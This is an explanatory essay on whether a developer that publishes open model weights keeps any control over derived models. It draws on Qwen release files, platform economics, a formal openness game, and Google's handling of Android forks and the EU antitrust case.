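# Does releasing open weights give up control over how derived models behave?

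## What a developer releases, what it keeps, and what control means

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download. These parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model's performance, and a current language model has billions of them. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own machines, with no connection to the organisation that trained it. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, several DeepSeek models and OpenAI's gpt-oss. People often call such models open source, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, prefer "open-weight" because the developer usually keeps back the training data and pipeline.

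A developer can release a model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Other people copy, retrain and compress the weights and publish the results, and the organisation that trained the original (the originator, from here on) cannot turn those copies off. But the copies still carry the originator's training, its text format and many of its settings, and their users often wait for its next version. Whether that leaves the originator with any control depends on what it released, what it kept, and what "control" means.

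### What is in the download

For example, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. The weights make up nearly all of the download, with 27 billion parameters taking up about 55 gigabytes at the original precision. A small configuration file comes with them and records the shape of the network, such as its 64 layers, so that a program can assemble the numbers.

The tokenizer cuts text into the numbered units a model reads and writes. Qwen gives this model a table of 248,320 units, including padding. The chat template is a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text format the model saw in training, and it sometimes adds default instructions. A later section explains why both matter more than their size suggests.

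The 27B model also comes with an Apache licence, a standard permissive software licence, and documentation called a model card. The card lists benchmark results, recommended settings and the programs Qwen suggests for running the model. These programs, known as serving software, load the weights and produce the output. Common ones are llama.cpp, vLLM and Transformers. They have their own maintainers, so a model is of little use to most people until someone adds support for it to these programs.

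Having a model's files is also different from being able to use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) call the first release and the second access. They calculate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally, even at reduced precision, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost $200,000 or more, excluding servers. Although anyone may download the model, few can afford the hardware to run it. Whoever makes a model small or cheap enough to run therefore gains some influence over how people encounter it.

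### What stays behind

Most originators keep the training data, the code that turned data into weights, and the next model. In *Open-Access AI*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) contrast this with ordinary open-source software, which any programmer can fork by starting a separately maintained version that no longer follows the original. Apple built its Darwin operating system on other people's open code in roughly this way. Nobel and colleagues argue that a true fork is impossible with weights alone, so no outsider could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3. In their account, fine-tuning adjusts the existing model, while creating a new architecture or rebuilding the model requires the original data.

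A developer that releases open weights probably doesn't keep general control over how derived models behave, since further training can take a model a long way from its starting point. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) describes a more limited dependence on the developer. An organisation can keep using and improving a checkpoint (a saved state of the weights) indefinitely, but it cannot change the original data mix or training objective without materials that the developer may never have released. If suitable new checkpoints stop coming, the organisation may reach a "dead end" that takes substantial effort to leave.

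Developers also keep their hosted services. Qwen offers Qwen Cloud to users who want managed infrastructure. According to its model card, the hosted version of the same model will have official built-in tools and a default context of one million tokens, compared with 262,144 for the downloaded version without extra configuration. The largest Qwen3.8 model, with 2.4 trillion parameters, also has published weights, but under terms that restrict commercial use, according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) by the industry analyst firm RedMonk. The arrangement resembles open core, a product strategy in which the central software is free to copy but valuable additions to it are proprietary.

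### What people make from the weights

A derivative is a model made from released weights. There are several ways to make one:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data to change how it behaves. The data may be a company's support tickets, or material chosen to strip out refusals.
- An adapter is a small set of extra weights, trained while the original ones stay fixed and then loaded alongside them.
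- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It involves no new training, though the rounding can cost some quality.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, for instance by averaging them.

A distilled model learns from another model's outputs and need not contain any of its weights. Some original developers have still tried to cover these models in their licences. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) lists licences for Google's Gemma and for DeepSeek-V2 that apply the same terms to models trained on those models' outputs.

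The people who make derivatives care about these distinctions. In *Qwen3.8-27B GGUF*, Chungulus tells downloaders that the copy is a plain quantization, not a fine-tune, a merge or an alignment change. Another *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF* states that Qwen and Alibaba Cloud have not endorsed it.

### From upload to product

Qwen made the largest decisions about Qwen3.8-27B before releasing it: what the model learned, how it splits text, and which licence applies. Qwen also set the defaults, under which the model writes out its reasoning before each answer, at the highest of three effort levels ("xhigh"), and keeps the reasoning from earlier turns in the conversation.

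The original files are too big for most home computers. *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, by a volunteer called bartowski, offers the model in more than two dozen quantized sizes, from 29 gigabytes down to 9.39, along with a full-precision copy. For people who don't know which to choose, bartowski recommends a file of 17.77 gigabytes, about a third of the original size. Making these files involved several choices. To decide which weights to round least, bartowski ran sample text through the model. Nearly two thirds of the sample was conversations involving tools and reasoning, and the rest was plain prose. In most of the files, bartowski used a coarser format for the layers that speed up generation by guessing several tokens ahead, because that format is fast. The files also depend on the maintainers of llama.cpp, since bartowski used a particular release of their program and a new architecture may need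 that release or a later one.

Qwen's defaults came with the weights. In the prompt format that bartowski lists, a conversation opens with "Reasoning effort is set to xhigh", then advice to think carefully and check assumptions, and then any system instruction the user has written. Someone who downloads the volunteer's file and types a question gets Qwen's instruction without asking for it. The page showed about 55,000 downloads in a month.

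Companies then put such models into products. AMD, the chip maker, directs its customers to Qwen3.8-27B through LM Studio, a desktop program for running models locally, and through its own Lemonade software for developers. AMD picks which model to feature and supplies settings for its chips. LM Studio determines what the user sees and sometimes whose copy of the model the user gets. For example, its page for an earlier model, *Qwen2.5 3B Instruct*, lists Qwen as the creator and bartowski as the source of the quantized files. The customer can still change nearly all of these choices.

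A product can also differ much more from its base model. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*, a Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the total compute. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor used the model through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership. So a contract was involved even though the weights were free to download, and a contract may give an original developer some control over one customer that it lacks over everyone else.

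### Does publication end control?

The usual view is that releasing open weights gives up control over how derived models behave. According to the text introducing Khawam (2026), *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, "developers lose control" once they publish weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) goes further, placing what happens to downloaded weights beyond the developer's "visibility, influence, or intent".

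*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy someone has downloaded. An episode in June 2026 showed how strong these controls are. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, Khawam reports, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Alibaba could not have disabled the copies of Qwen3.8-27B that people had already downloaded, even if ordered to. The government later reversed its decision, but by then, a commentary in Lawfare recounts, the defence contractor Palantir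 was advising customers to adopt open weights so that they could "control their fate".

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal protections such as licence terms give little practical security once the weights are public. It cites the alleged military use of Meta's models despite an explicit ban in the licence.

The rival view is that publishing a model's weights divides control among several parties and leaves the original developer with a share. Foster, who studies how leading firms govern the companies that depend on them, calls releases like Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek "controlled openness". He argues that users gain a great deal of freedom but still depend on the developer because of licence conditions, missing data and the cost of computing, while the developer gains a chance to set the field's standards. Foster grants that licences are a weak form of contract, since they are enforced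 only after a breach, and he says that his scheme still needs empirical testing. The scheme identifies where power might lie and gives examples, but it does not measure how much power each party has.

A second commentary in Lawfare makes the case at the level of countries. It likens Chinese open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment of earlier years, in that both are nearly free but useless without an expensive stack of other components. This is hard to accept for a model like Qwen3.8-27B, which needs only an 18-gigabyte file and a free program to run on a well-equipped personal computer. It is more plausible for Moonshot's Kimi K3, which at 2.8 trillion parameters is, as RedMonk notes, very unlikely to run on anyone's own machine.

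Tse and colleagues partly agree with both sides. They accept that the original developer has lost its means of control, but they see oversight passing to a "distributed set of actors" that includes the people who adapt models, hosting services and application makers. They regard platforms such as Hugging Face, which host most of these files, as one of the main remaining means of control.

### Direct control and influence

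Much of this disagreement comes from using "control" to mean two different things. Direct control is the power to permit, stop, monitor or change a particular use. Influence is the power to shape what others do by setting defaults and expectations and making some choices easier than others, without being able to forbid anything. Anthropic had direct control over Fable 5 in June 2026. Qwen has influence over the person who downloads bartowski's file and never looks at the opening instruction. Here, residual control means any direct control or influence the originator still has after release.

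A small dispute over Qwen's chat template shows both Qwen's influence on people who use its models and outside influence on Qwen. Anthropic's coding program, Claude Code, asks for "high" reasoning effort by default, and vLLM passes that setting on unchanged. Qwen's template had no such level, so requests failed. Anybody affected could have edited the template in their own copy, but an outside user instead submitted a proposal to Qwen's repository, *fix(chat_template): accept reasoning_effort="high"*, to treat "high" as "xhigh". In *Update chat_template.jinja*, edwardyoon79 asked for another correction, to the "medium" setting. People take such requests to Qwen because everybody else downloads its version. Qwen was itself under pressure to change the template because of a default in a competitor's product.

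Influence works only on people who are willing to go along with it, so it does nothing against someone who fine-tunes a model to remove what the original developer put there. The difference between influence and control also matters for accountability, if responsibility ought to follow control.

### Four tests

"Control" is too loose to apply directly to operating systems, licences and fine-tuning experiments alike. Four narrower questions can replace it. The first two are about direct control, and the other two are mostly about influence.

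1. Can the originator stop a use? On a hosted service it can block an account. With downloaded weights it can ask a platform to take files down, which, as Solaiman and colleagues observe, may limit who gets them from then on, but it cannot reach a copy on a private machine. A licence or a commercial contract may offer a remedy in court, provided the originator finds out about the use at all.

2. Can it change copies that people have already downloaded? Qwen revised the documentation of an earlier model, Qwen3-8B, about a month after uploading it, and added a licence file some two months after that. Those edits reach only people who download again. The same goes for safety fixes, which work, Tse and colleagues point out, only if developers downstream choose to adopt them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes the other side of the bargain: the adopter decides when to change versions,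 and takes on the maintenance.

3. Can it set what people get when they modify nothing? Here the originator's position is much stronger, as the default effort level in Qwen3.8 shows. It shares that position with others, though. Bartowski's recommended file and AMD's recommended settings are defaults too, and a user of a finished product may never see Qwen's.

4. Can it shape the next generation of derivatives? The originator chooses whether there will be a next model, when its weights appear and on what terms. RedMonk found Moonshot tightening its licence between Kimi K2 and K3, and Meta moving from open Llama models to Muse Spark, which it launched closed. Anyone who had planned to build on the successor had to adjust. How much this power is worth depends on the alternatives: about half of the 96 models that RedMonk tracks are open in some fashion, and a developer who dislikes one originator's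 terms can often start again from another's weights.

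## Economic theory of opening a core and keeping what surrounds it

Alibaba lets anyone copy Qwen3.8-27B and sells hosting for it. Computer companies tried similar arrangements with operating systems in the late 1990s. Economists, lawyers and management scholars have since worked out why a company would give away something expensive and how much control it could expect to keep.

### Why a company gives away a core

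A computer platform is a shared base, such as an operating system, on which other firms build products. Its owner needs those firms to adopt it but must also keep enough of the proceeds to pay for its development. West (2003), in *How open is open enough?*, calls these two needs adoption and appropriability. Giving away more of the platform encourages adoption but makes it harder for the owner to keep the proceeds. West studied how Apple, IBM and Sun Microsystems handled this conflict once free systems such as Linux began to compete with their own.

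Apple gave outsiders full rights to the lowest layers of Mac OS X and kept the layers above proprietary. Sun published all the source code of Java, its programming platform, but charged royalties for commercial redistribution and required compatibility tests to prevent forks. Sun's chief scientist, Bill Joy, had rejected a licence that would have required everyone to share their changes, because under it he would "lose control". IBM backed Linux, which it didn't own, and could afford to because it made its money from services and large machines.

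Alibaba's terms for the 27B model resemble Apple's terms for the lower layers, and its terms for the largest Qwen3.8 model resemble Sun's.

West describes disclosure as an "irrevocable waiver" of the ability to profit from the disclosed technology. A company should therefore open the layers it doesn't expect to make money on. West found that companies stayed proprietary when they could, and opened up when their market share was too small to pay for their own research or when buyers insisted on shared standards. His evidence comes from three case studies of firms that had already succeeded with closed platforms. He warns that the pattern may not hold for newcomers, and most AI developers are newcomers.

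A platform's owner can lose control of it by keeping the wrong layer, as IBM did with the personal computer. IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft. Other firms copied the rest of the machine, and control passed to the two suppliers. IBM then spent billions of dollars over a decade trying to win it back. By analogy, chip makers or hosting companies may gain control over open-weight models, and the originator may get little of it.

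Barnett (2010), in *The Host's Dilemma*, gives a different reason for opening a core. A firm that builds on someone else's platform risks the owner raising the price once the firm has invested. Suppose a hospital-software company would spend $2 million adapting a model and expects to earn $3 million from it. If the owner could later demand $1.5 million for continued access, the company would lose $500,000, so it never starts. An owner that gives the core away, which Barnett calls strategic forfeiture, can no longer make that demand, so the company can safely invest. The owner still has to cover its costs, so it controls access to other goods that customers want along with the core.

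Forfeiting the core persuades people only if the owner can't take it back. So if Barnett is right, an originator's remaining control should come mostly from what it still sells or hasn't released. For example, Moonshot could tighten its licence for Kimi K3, but people who already had Kimi K2 could keep using it under the old terms.

The management scholar Kevin Boudreau drew a related distinction in 2010 between granting access to a platform and devolving control over it. *Exploiting and Defending Open Digital Platforms with Boundary Resources* (Karhu, Gustafsson and Lyytinen, 2018) builds on this distinction. An owner grants access by providing interfaces through which outsiders can add products, as a company does when it lets developers send requests to a hosted model. It devolves control by giving up its rights in the core, for instance through an open-source licence. Publishing a model's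 weights devolves control over that model but not over its successor.

### Tools that also restrain

Platform owners steer independent developers partly through the software tools and rules that connect the two groups. *Balancing platform control and external contribution in third-party development* (Ghazawneh and Henfridsson, 2012) calls these tools and rules boundary resources. An owner "resources" the platform by giving developers new abilities, such as access to a phone's location, and "secures" it by restraining them, for example by changing the developer agreement. Owners often do both at once, since a developer who wants the tools has to accept the agreement.

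Ghazawneh and Henfridsson built their theory on Apple's iPhone, which they chose as an extreme case, and they place open-source software near the decentralised end of the range of control. The theory therefore needs adjusting for open weights. A chat template is a boundary resource in that it gives developers a text format that works, but Qwen can't stop anyone from rewriting its template. An owner needs something it can withhold in order to restrain people. Google could withhold its app store and other services from phone makers that used Android, as the next section describes. An originator that has published its weights may have only the next model, a commercial contract or a claim in court.

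Outsiders sometimes accept restrictions because they benefit from them. Yoo (2016) explains in *Open Source, Modular Platforms, and the Challenge of Fragmentation* that the parts of an operating system have to work together even though different people write them. If every phone maker changes the system in its own way, an app written for one phone may fail on another, and its developer must adapt it for each version, which is called porting. Compatibility tests reduce this work, and Yoo concludes that successful open platforms will always have some constraints of this sort. He thanks Google for financial support, and his conclusions favour Google's restrictions on Android, but porting takes work regardless of who funded the research.

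The argument applies only partly to models, because the pressure to stay compatible protects a model's format much better than its behaviour. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen don't have to work with each other, but each has to work with llama.cpp or another serving program, which is written for known architectures, tokenizers and text formats. A developer who changes any of these may have to write new support code. Training away the model's refusals changes none of them, so the resulting model loads as easily as the original.

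### What it costs to keep a fork

Karhu and colleagues cite an estimate by Barnett that a company copying the core of a mobile platform saves at least $1 billion to $2 billion on initial development. It saves more with each later version, but only if its copy stays compatible and it keeps merging the owner's new code into its own.

Suppose a team maintains a fork and needs 10 engineer-weeks to merge each upstream release, meaning each new version from the original project. Merging takes 20 engineer-weeks a year if there are two releases and 80 if there are eight. If the team's own changes are worth 50 engineer-weeks a year to it, the team gains 30 at two releases a year, breaks even at five, and loses 30 at eight. The original project's owner can therefore make diverging more work by releasing more often, without forbidding anything.

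This calculation assumes that every merge takes the same amount of work. Smaller releases usually contain fewer conflicts, so the total work may rise more slowly. Suppose instead that each merge takes 4 engineer-weeks of testing, whatever its size, and that resolving a year's conflicts takes 12 engineer-weeks in total.

| Releases a year | Cost at 10 weeks per merge | Cost at 4 weeks per merge plus 12 a year |
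|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 28 |
| 8 | 80 | 44 |

Under the second assumption, the fork still comes out ahead at eight releases a year, but by only 6 engineer-weeks. Frequent releases give the owner the most power when each one adds a lot of new code or needs a lot of testing.

The forker can reduce its maintenance work by skipping some of the owner's releases, but it then goes longer without new features and security fixes. It can also offer its changes to the original project, so that the owner's engineers maintain them, or keep its changes small and away from the parts that the owner rewrites most often. These last two options bring the fork closer to the owner's design.

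### Why a frozen file escapes the bill

People who fine-tune open weights don't have to merge later releases into their model. Somebody who downloads Qwen3.8-27B and fine-tunes it on support tickets can run the result for years, with no extra work when Qwen publishes new models. They may only have to maintain the serving software.

Developers have to update their derived models only if their users want the successor. They then usually fine-tune the new model on the saved data and test the result, rather than merge the new weights into the old ones. If this takes 3 engineer-weeks, a new model appears eight times a year and competitors adopt every one, keeping up takes 24 engineer-weeks a year.

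A developer who has to move to a newer model can also choose one from a different originator. If moving to the next Qwen takes 3 engineer-weeks and moving to a rival's model takes 5, because the prompts and text format differ, Qwen's advantage is 2 engineer-weeks of work. The developer will choose the rival's model if it is better by more than that. The gap is much larger for a fork of an operating system, since changing to another system could mean rewriting most of the fork's code.

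### A game between a developer and a fine-tuner

Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, analyse how open a developer would choose to make a model. In their game, a generalist has trained a general-purpose model, and a specialist fine-tunes it for a particular field. Before either player moves, a regulator announces how open a model must be to count as open source and the penalty a developer pays if its model falls short. The penalty represents the cost of complying with rules that exempt open-source models.

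The players first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then chooses a level of openness, ω, from 0 (no release) to 1 (every component public, with no restrictions on use). Finally, the specialist raises the model's performance from its starting level, α₀, to a level it chooses, α₁. In the basic version, revenue equals α₁.

Openness makes the model cheaper for the specialist to improve, but leaves the specialist to pay for running it. The generalist saves on hosting and spends more on preparing the release. It also gives up part of its share of revenue and gets a benefit to its reputation instead. Working backwards from the last move, Qiu and colleagues find that a specialist who takes part will choose

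α₁ = α₀ + ω(1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω) / 2

where δ is the generalist's bargained share and c is the cost of running the model per unit of performance. Take a starting performance of 1, an even split (δ = 0.5) and c = 0.01. The specialist then improves the model by about 0.03 when openness is 0.1, by 0.19 when it is 0.5, and by 0.50 when the model is fully open. But the generalist can't charge for a fully open model. If reputation is worth a tenth of final performance, it receives about 0.15, compared with about 0.5 in revenue from a nearly closed model, before costs in both cases.

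The theory's main result is that a generalist with a strong model tends to keep it closed, because it sells well without a specialist's help. A generalist with a weaker model may open it partway, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue the two share. Alibaba fits this pattern, since it sets looser terms for its 27B model than for its largest one.

When the starting model is weak, regulation with a well-chosen threshold and penalty can leave both players better off, but when it is strong, regulation can at most shift benefits from the generalist to the specialist. If the threshold is too demanding for the size of the penalty, the generalist pays the penalty and stays closed, which hurts both players without making the model any more open. If the threshold and penalty are both extreme, the generalist withdraws the model.

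Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they reduce openness to a single number and leave out safety risks and competition between generalists. Their proofs also depend on particular cost functions. Two other simplifications matter more for the question of control. The game ends after one release, so the generalist has no later model to withhold. The specialist can also only improve the model or leave it unchanged, whereas real fine-tuners can make it behave in ways the originator dislikes. The game therefore helps explain why a company would publish weights, but not who controls how derived models behave afterwards.

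### Do free weights entrench large firms?

In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) doubt that openness in AI spreads power the way people expect open-source software to. They argue, in a passage reproduced by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), that AI systems depend on specialised and costly resources held by a few large technology companies. They developed the argument in a 2024 Nature article, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which objects that talk of openness often distracts from this concentration. If they are right, free weights can strengthen a large firm, because outsiders improve and popularise a model whose successor only a few companies can afford to train.

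*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes this advantage as "infrastructural power", a company's control over what it opens, when, and on what conditions. A company can disclose selectively and earn a reputation for openness while giving up little.

The counterargument is that free copying limits what an owner can charge. Yoo points out that anyone who thinks the price is too high can use open-source code to develop an alternative. Weights under a permissive licence work similarly. If Alibaba charged three times what it costs to run Qwen3.8-27B, another hosting company could offer the same model for less. West, drawing on earlier economic work, expects competition to push prices down to the cost of supply when sellers have no legal or practical protection against imitation.

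Market figures are a problem for both sides. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites work finding that closed models had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy. The cheaper open models had not displaced the large closed developers, but the companies that released them were not earning much revenue from them either.

The two arguments are mostly about different goods. Copying keeps down the price of a model that is already public, while Widder and colleagues worry about who can produce the next one. A free copy doesn't address that worry without the training data, but competition between originators might, because developers could then wait for another company's next model.

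### What the theory predicts

The original developer is likely to have strong influence over derivatives that need its continuing support, and weak influence over those that need only a single download. A browser maker that builds on another company's code needs security fixes for as long as people use the browser, so it is likely to stay close to the original. Someone who wants a model without refusals needs only one file and some training data, so the original developer's release schedule won't slow them down.

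Records of who builds on which models can be used to test this theory. It predicts that developers will move to the next model in a family when it is clearly better, and will switch to another family once a rival's lead outweighs the expense and effort of switching. If an originator stopped publishing weights, fewer new derivatives of its models would appear, but existing ones would keep running. Fine-tuners would keep the tokenizer and chat template even when the licence lets them change both, but would freely alter the model's tone and refusals. Companies that want a contract or early access would follow licence terms more often than anonymous uploaders, who want nothing further from the originator.

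Experiments on fine-tuned models could prove the second half of the prediction wrong. Programmers who fork an operating system can read its code and delete what they don't want, but fine-tuners can't read weights that way and may unknowingly pass on behaviors from the original training. If those behaviors survive fine-tuning, the original developer can influence a derived model for years through a single download, even when the derived model's maker needs nothing more from the developer.

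## Android: how Google steered a free operating system

Google publishes the source code of Android, its operating system for phones and tablets, under the Apache licence. Anyone may copy the code, change it and sell devices that run the result, without paying Google or showing it the changes. Yet in September 2012, Google made the computer maker Acer drop a phone running Alibaba's modified version shortly before its launch. Google could do this because Acer also wanted things that Google had never given away, not because of anything in the Apache licence.

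Android is therefore a good test of the prediction that an owner keeps strong influence over people who need its continuing support, but little over people who need only a single download. It is also unusually well documented, and the sources include a detailed academic case study and the papers from a thirteen-year European competition case.

### Five forks

Karhu and colleagues reconstructed how Google dealt with companies that built rival systems from its code. They collected 178 documents (1,855 pages) covering November 2007 to March 2017, including news reports, company blogs, developers' forums, licences and contracts. They logged 66 events, checked each against a second source, and kept the 22 that marked a step in the contest, such as a company copying part of Android, Google responding, or the company giving way. They also listed 16 boundary resources, including the open-source licence,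 the app store and the compatibility tests.

| Fork | What its makers did | Position by 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| CyanogenMod | Volunteers modified the core and added Google's own apps without permission; a company grew out of the project in 2013 | The commercial effort had failed; volunteers continued the code as LineageOS |
| Xiaomi MIUI | A Chinese phone maker modified the core and used local apps and services | Successful in China; licensed Google's services elsewhere |
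| Amazon Fire OS | Amazon modified the core, opened its own app store and copied Google's interfaces | Amazon was the world's third-largest tablet maker; its phone had done less well |
| Nokia X | Nokia took much the same approach as Amazon | Nokia had ended it within a year |
| Jolla Sailfish | Jolla built on a different core and added software that runs Android apps | Sony had adapted one of its phone designs to run it |

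Karhu and colleagues group Google's defences into six types. Google closed parts of the code, enforced its contract with manufacturers, threatened legal action over its app store, rebranded that store, rewrote the store's terms for developers, and moved its interfaces into a proprietary library.

The study is better evidence of what Google did than of why. Karhu and colleagues mostly infer motives from the order of events. They checked their reading against three executive interviews, one conducted by someone else, and only five of the 30 executives they polled replied. Some of the five saw most of Google's moves as ordinary platform management. The choice of cases matters too, because Aliyun, the Alibaba system that Google kept off Acer's phone, is among the 22 events but not the five forks. Karhu and colleagues also call forking "hostile" and "exploitative", though Google's own licence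 allows it.

### Closing the layers around the core

Google's first clash was with CyanogenMod. On 21 September 2009 its developers released a version that included Gmail and Android Market, Google's app store at the time. Three days later Google sent a cease-and-desist letter. It had never put these apps under an open licence. CyanogenMod stopped bundling the apps, and users began installing them separately. According to the project's leader, Google's engineers helped work out that arrangement.

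In 2010 Google began closing apps whose code it had published. Between the Froyo release in May and the Gingerbread release in December, it moved its search, music, calendar and camera apps, among others, to closed development. Anyone could still use the old versions, which stayed public, but Google stopped improving them. A company that wanted a modern calendar had to write one or make a deal with Google. Karhu and colleagues believe that Xiaomi's launch of MIUI that August prompted the change. The dates fit, but Gingerbread came only four months later, which is a short time to plan and carry out such a shift, so Google may have decided earlier.

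Google licenses Google Maps, its app store and its other services only for devices that pass a suite of compatibility tests. The tests check whether a device implements Android as the compatibility definition document requires. A manufacturer can still sell a phone that fails, since the Apache licence doesn't require passing the tests, but the phone comes without the store where most people get their apps.

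Amazon's first Fire tablet, in September 2011, was a bigger threat to Google than MIUI. Google had already lost the Chinese market because of government policy, whereas Amazon was selling in the United States and Europe. Amazon also competed with Google in selling films, books and music, and a year later it made Microsoft's Bing the default search engine on its tablets. Google earns most of its Android revenue from advertising around search and its other services. In March 2012 Google added music and books to Android Market and renamed it Google Play, which gave the store Google's own brand instead of a name shared with everyone who used Android.

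Acer planned to launch a phone with Alibaba's Aliyun system on 13 September that year. It belonged to the Open Handset Alliance, the group of companies that made approved Android devices. Alibaba said Google had warned Acer that it would end their cooperation on Android and stop licensing other technology to Acer if the launch went ahead. Google replied that compatibility was "at the heart of the Android ecosystem" and that incompatible versions weakened it. Acer called off the launch, which left Alibaba free to keep developing Aliyun but without its manufacturer.

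### Play Services and the two-year lag

An app usually doesn't contain its own maps or method of finding the phone's location. It gets both through an application programming interface, or API, a fixed set of commands that the system carries out. Amazon wrote its own software to carry out the same commands, so that developers could bring their existing apps to Fire tablets with almost no changes. On 16 September 2012, it announced a copy of the Google Maps interface.

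Ten days later Google released Google Play Services, a proprietary library that contains both the interfaces and the code that implements them. Google supplies it only on approved Android devices. If a developer builds an app on the library and then offers the app on a fork, some of the functions it calls will be missing. The fork's maker has to write substitutes, or the developer has to change the app.

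Google can also update Play Services without waiting for a new version of Android or for manufacturers to distribute one. This let Google add to its interfaces faster than Amazon could copy them. Amazon did not match the second version of Google's maps interface until December 2014, two years after its release.

A ten-day gap is far too short for Google to have built the library in response to Amazon's announcement. Play Services also had an ordinary purpose, which was to bring new features to the many phones running old versions of Android. But its effect on forks didn't depend on Google's motive, and the chief technology officer of one fork told Karhu and colleagues that it was a clever defence. It also let Google change software on devices that people already owned, which the publisher of a model's weights cannot do.

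Amazon next tried to reach Android users through Google's store. On 9 September 2014 it released an app there that could sell Amazon's digital content, including apps. Google's terms at the time banned apps whose "primary purpose" was to distribute other apps. Sixteen days after the release, Google extended the ban to any product that had this as "a purpose", and Amazon replaced its app with one limited to shopping.

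### The agreements that covered every device

Google's anti-fragmentation agreements allowed it to threaten Acer over a single phone. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store had to sign a distribution agreement, but first it had to accept an anti-fragmentation agreement. This required every device it sold with Android, or with anything derived from Android, to meet Google's compatibility standard, even if the device had no Google software on it.

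Suppose a manufacturer sells ten million phones a year with the Play Store and wants to try selling fifty thousand tablets with Amazon's system. Although the tablets need nothing from Google, selling them would break the manufacturer's agreement with Google and risk losing the Play Store on all ten million phones, so the manufacturer is unlikely to try.

The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, found in July 2018 that Google had abused a dominant position in this way since 2011. *Antitrust* (2018), the press release announcing the decision, says manufacturers that wanted Google's apps could not sell "even a single" device running an unapproved fork. The Play Store accounted for more than 90% of app downloads on Android devices outside China, and users could not lawfully install it if a phone came without it. The Commission had evidence that the agreements kept several large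 manufacturers from selling Fire OS devices. It fined Google €4.34 billion for this and two other practices, which concerned promoting its search engine and browser.

The Commission objected to Google extending its compatibility rules to devices that didn't carry Google's own apps, but not to the rules for devices that did, or to Google's open-source model.

Google challenged the decision in the EU's General Court, which rejected most of its case in September 2022. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) recounts the General Court's finding that six of the largest manufacturers had refused to make devices running Amazon's fork, Fire OS, and had told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their agreements with Google. The General Court also concluded from Google's internal documents that one aim of the agreements was to deny commercial outlets to makers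 of incompatible forks. These documents are much stronger evidence of motive than the sequence of dates in the academic study.

### Google's defence

Google argued, much as Yoo does for open platforms in general, that compatibility benefited everyone who used Android and that fragmentation could threaten the platform's survival. The General Court held that the compatibility argument concerned phones with Google's apps, whose compatibility rules the Commission had not challenged, and was irrelevant to devices without them. It did not say the argument itself was wrong. It added that, given how strong Android had become, the risk to its survival could not justify shutting forks out of every market.

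The court also rejected Google's other defences. Google said that bad forks would damage its reputation. The court answered that Google could have registered trade marks to reserve the name "Android" for approved devices, and that Google had given no detailed evidence that this would fail. Google also complained that others would profit from its investment, a possibility the court considered inherent in Google's choice to publish the code. Finally, Google said the Commission should have weighed the benefits of the agreements against the harm. The court saw no need to, because Google could have kept its own devices compatible with each other without excluding anyone else's.

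The General Court had relied on Android's growth to show that forks did not threaten it. On appeal, Google pointed out that Android may have grown partly because the agreements kept forks out. It said the court should have looked at open-source systems whose owners had done less to prevent fragmentation. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not decide the point, because appeals to it cover only questions of law and it treated Google's argument as an attempt to reopen the facts. The General Court's finding that forks did not threaten Android therefore stands.

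The Court of Justice dismissed the whole appeal on 2 July 2026, leaving a final fine of €4.125 billion (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Google Android*, press release, 2026). The General Court had slightly reduced the Commission's original fine after striking out its finding on some of Google's revenue-sharing deals (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court largely confirms the Commission’s decision*, 2022). The fine also covers the practices that favoured Google's search engine and browser, so it can't be used to measure the harm to forks.

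### Two source releases a year

Google can no longer lawfully use those agreements against forks in Europe, but it still decides when to publish new code. Until 2026 it usually released the source within days of updating its own Pixel phones, which it had recently been doing four times a year. In January it cut the source releases to two a year, in the second and fourth quarters. A spokesperson said this would simplify development and make the code more stable and secure, according to Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026). The Android Open Source Project gives similar reasons in its notice to developers. Google said it would keep publishing security patches every month.

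The first year under this schedule went as follows. QPR stands for quarterly platform release, a smaller update between the yearly versions.

| Version | On Google's Pixel phones | Source code published |
|---|---|---|
| Android 17 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Android 17 QPR1 | 15 September 2026 | Early December 2026, with QPR2 |
| Android 17 QPR2 | 10 November 2026 | Early December 2026 |

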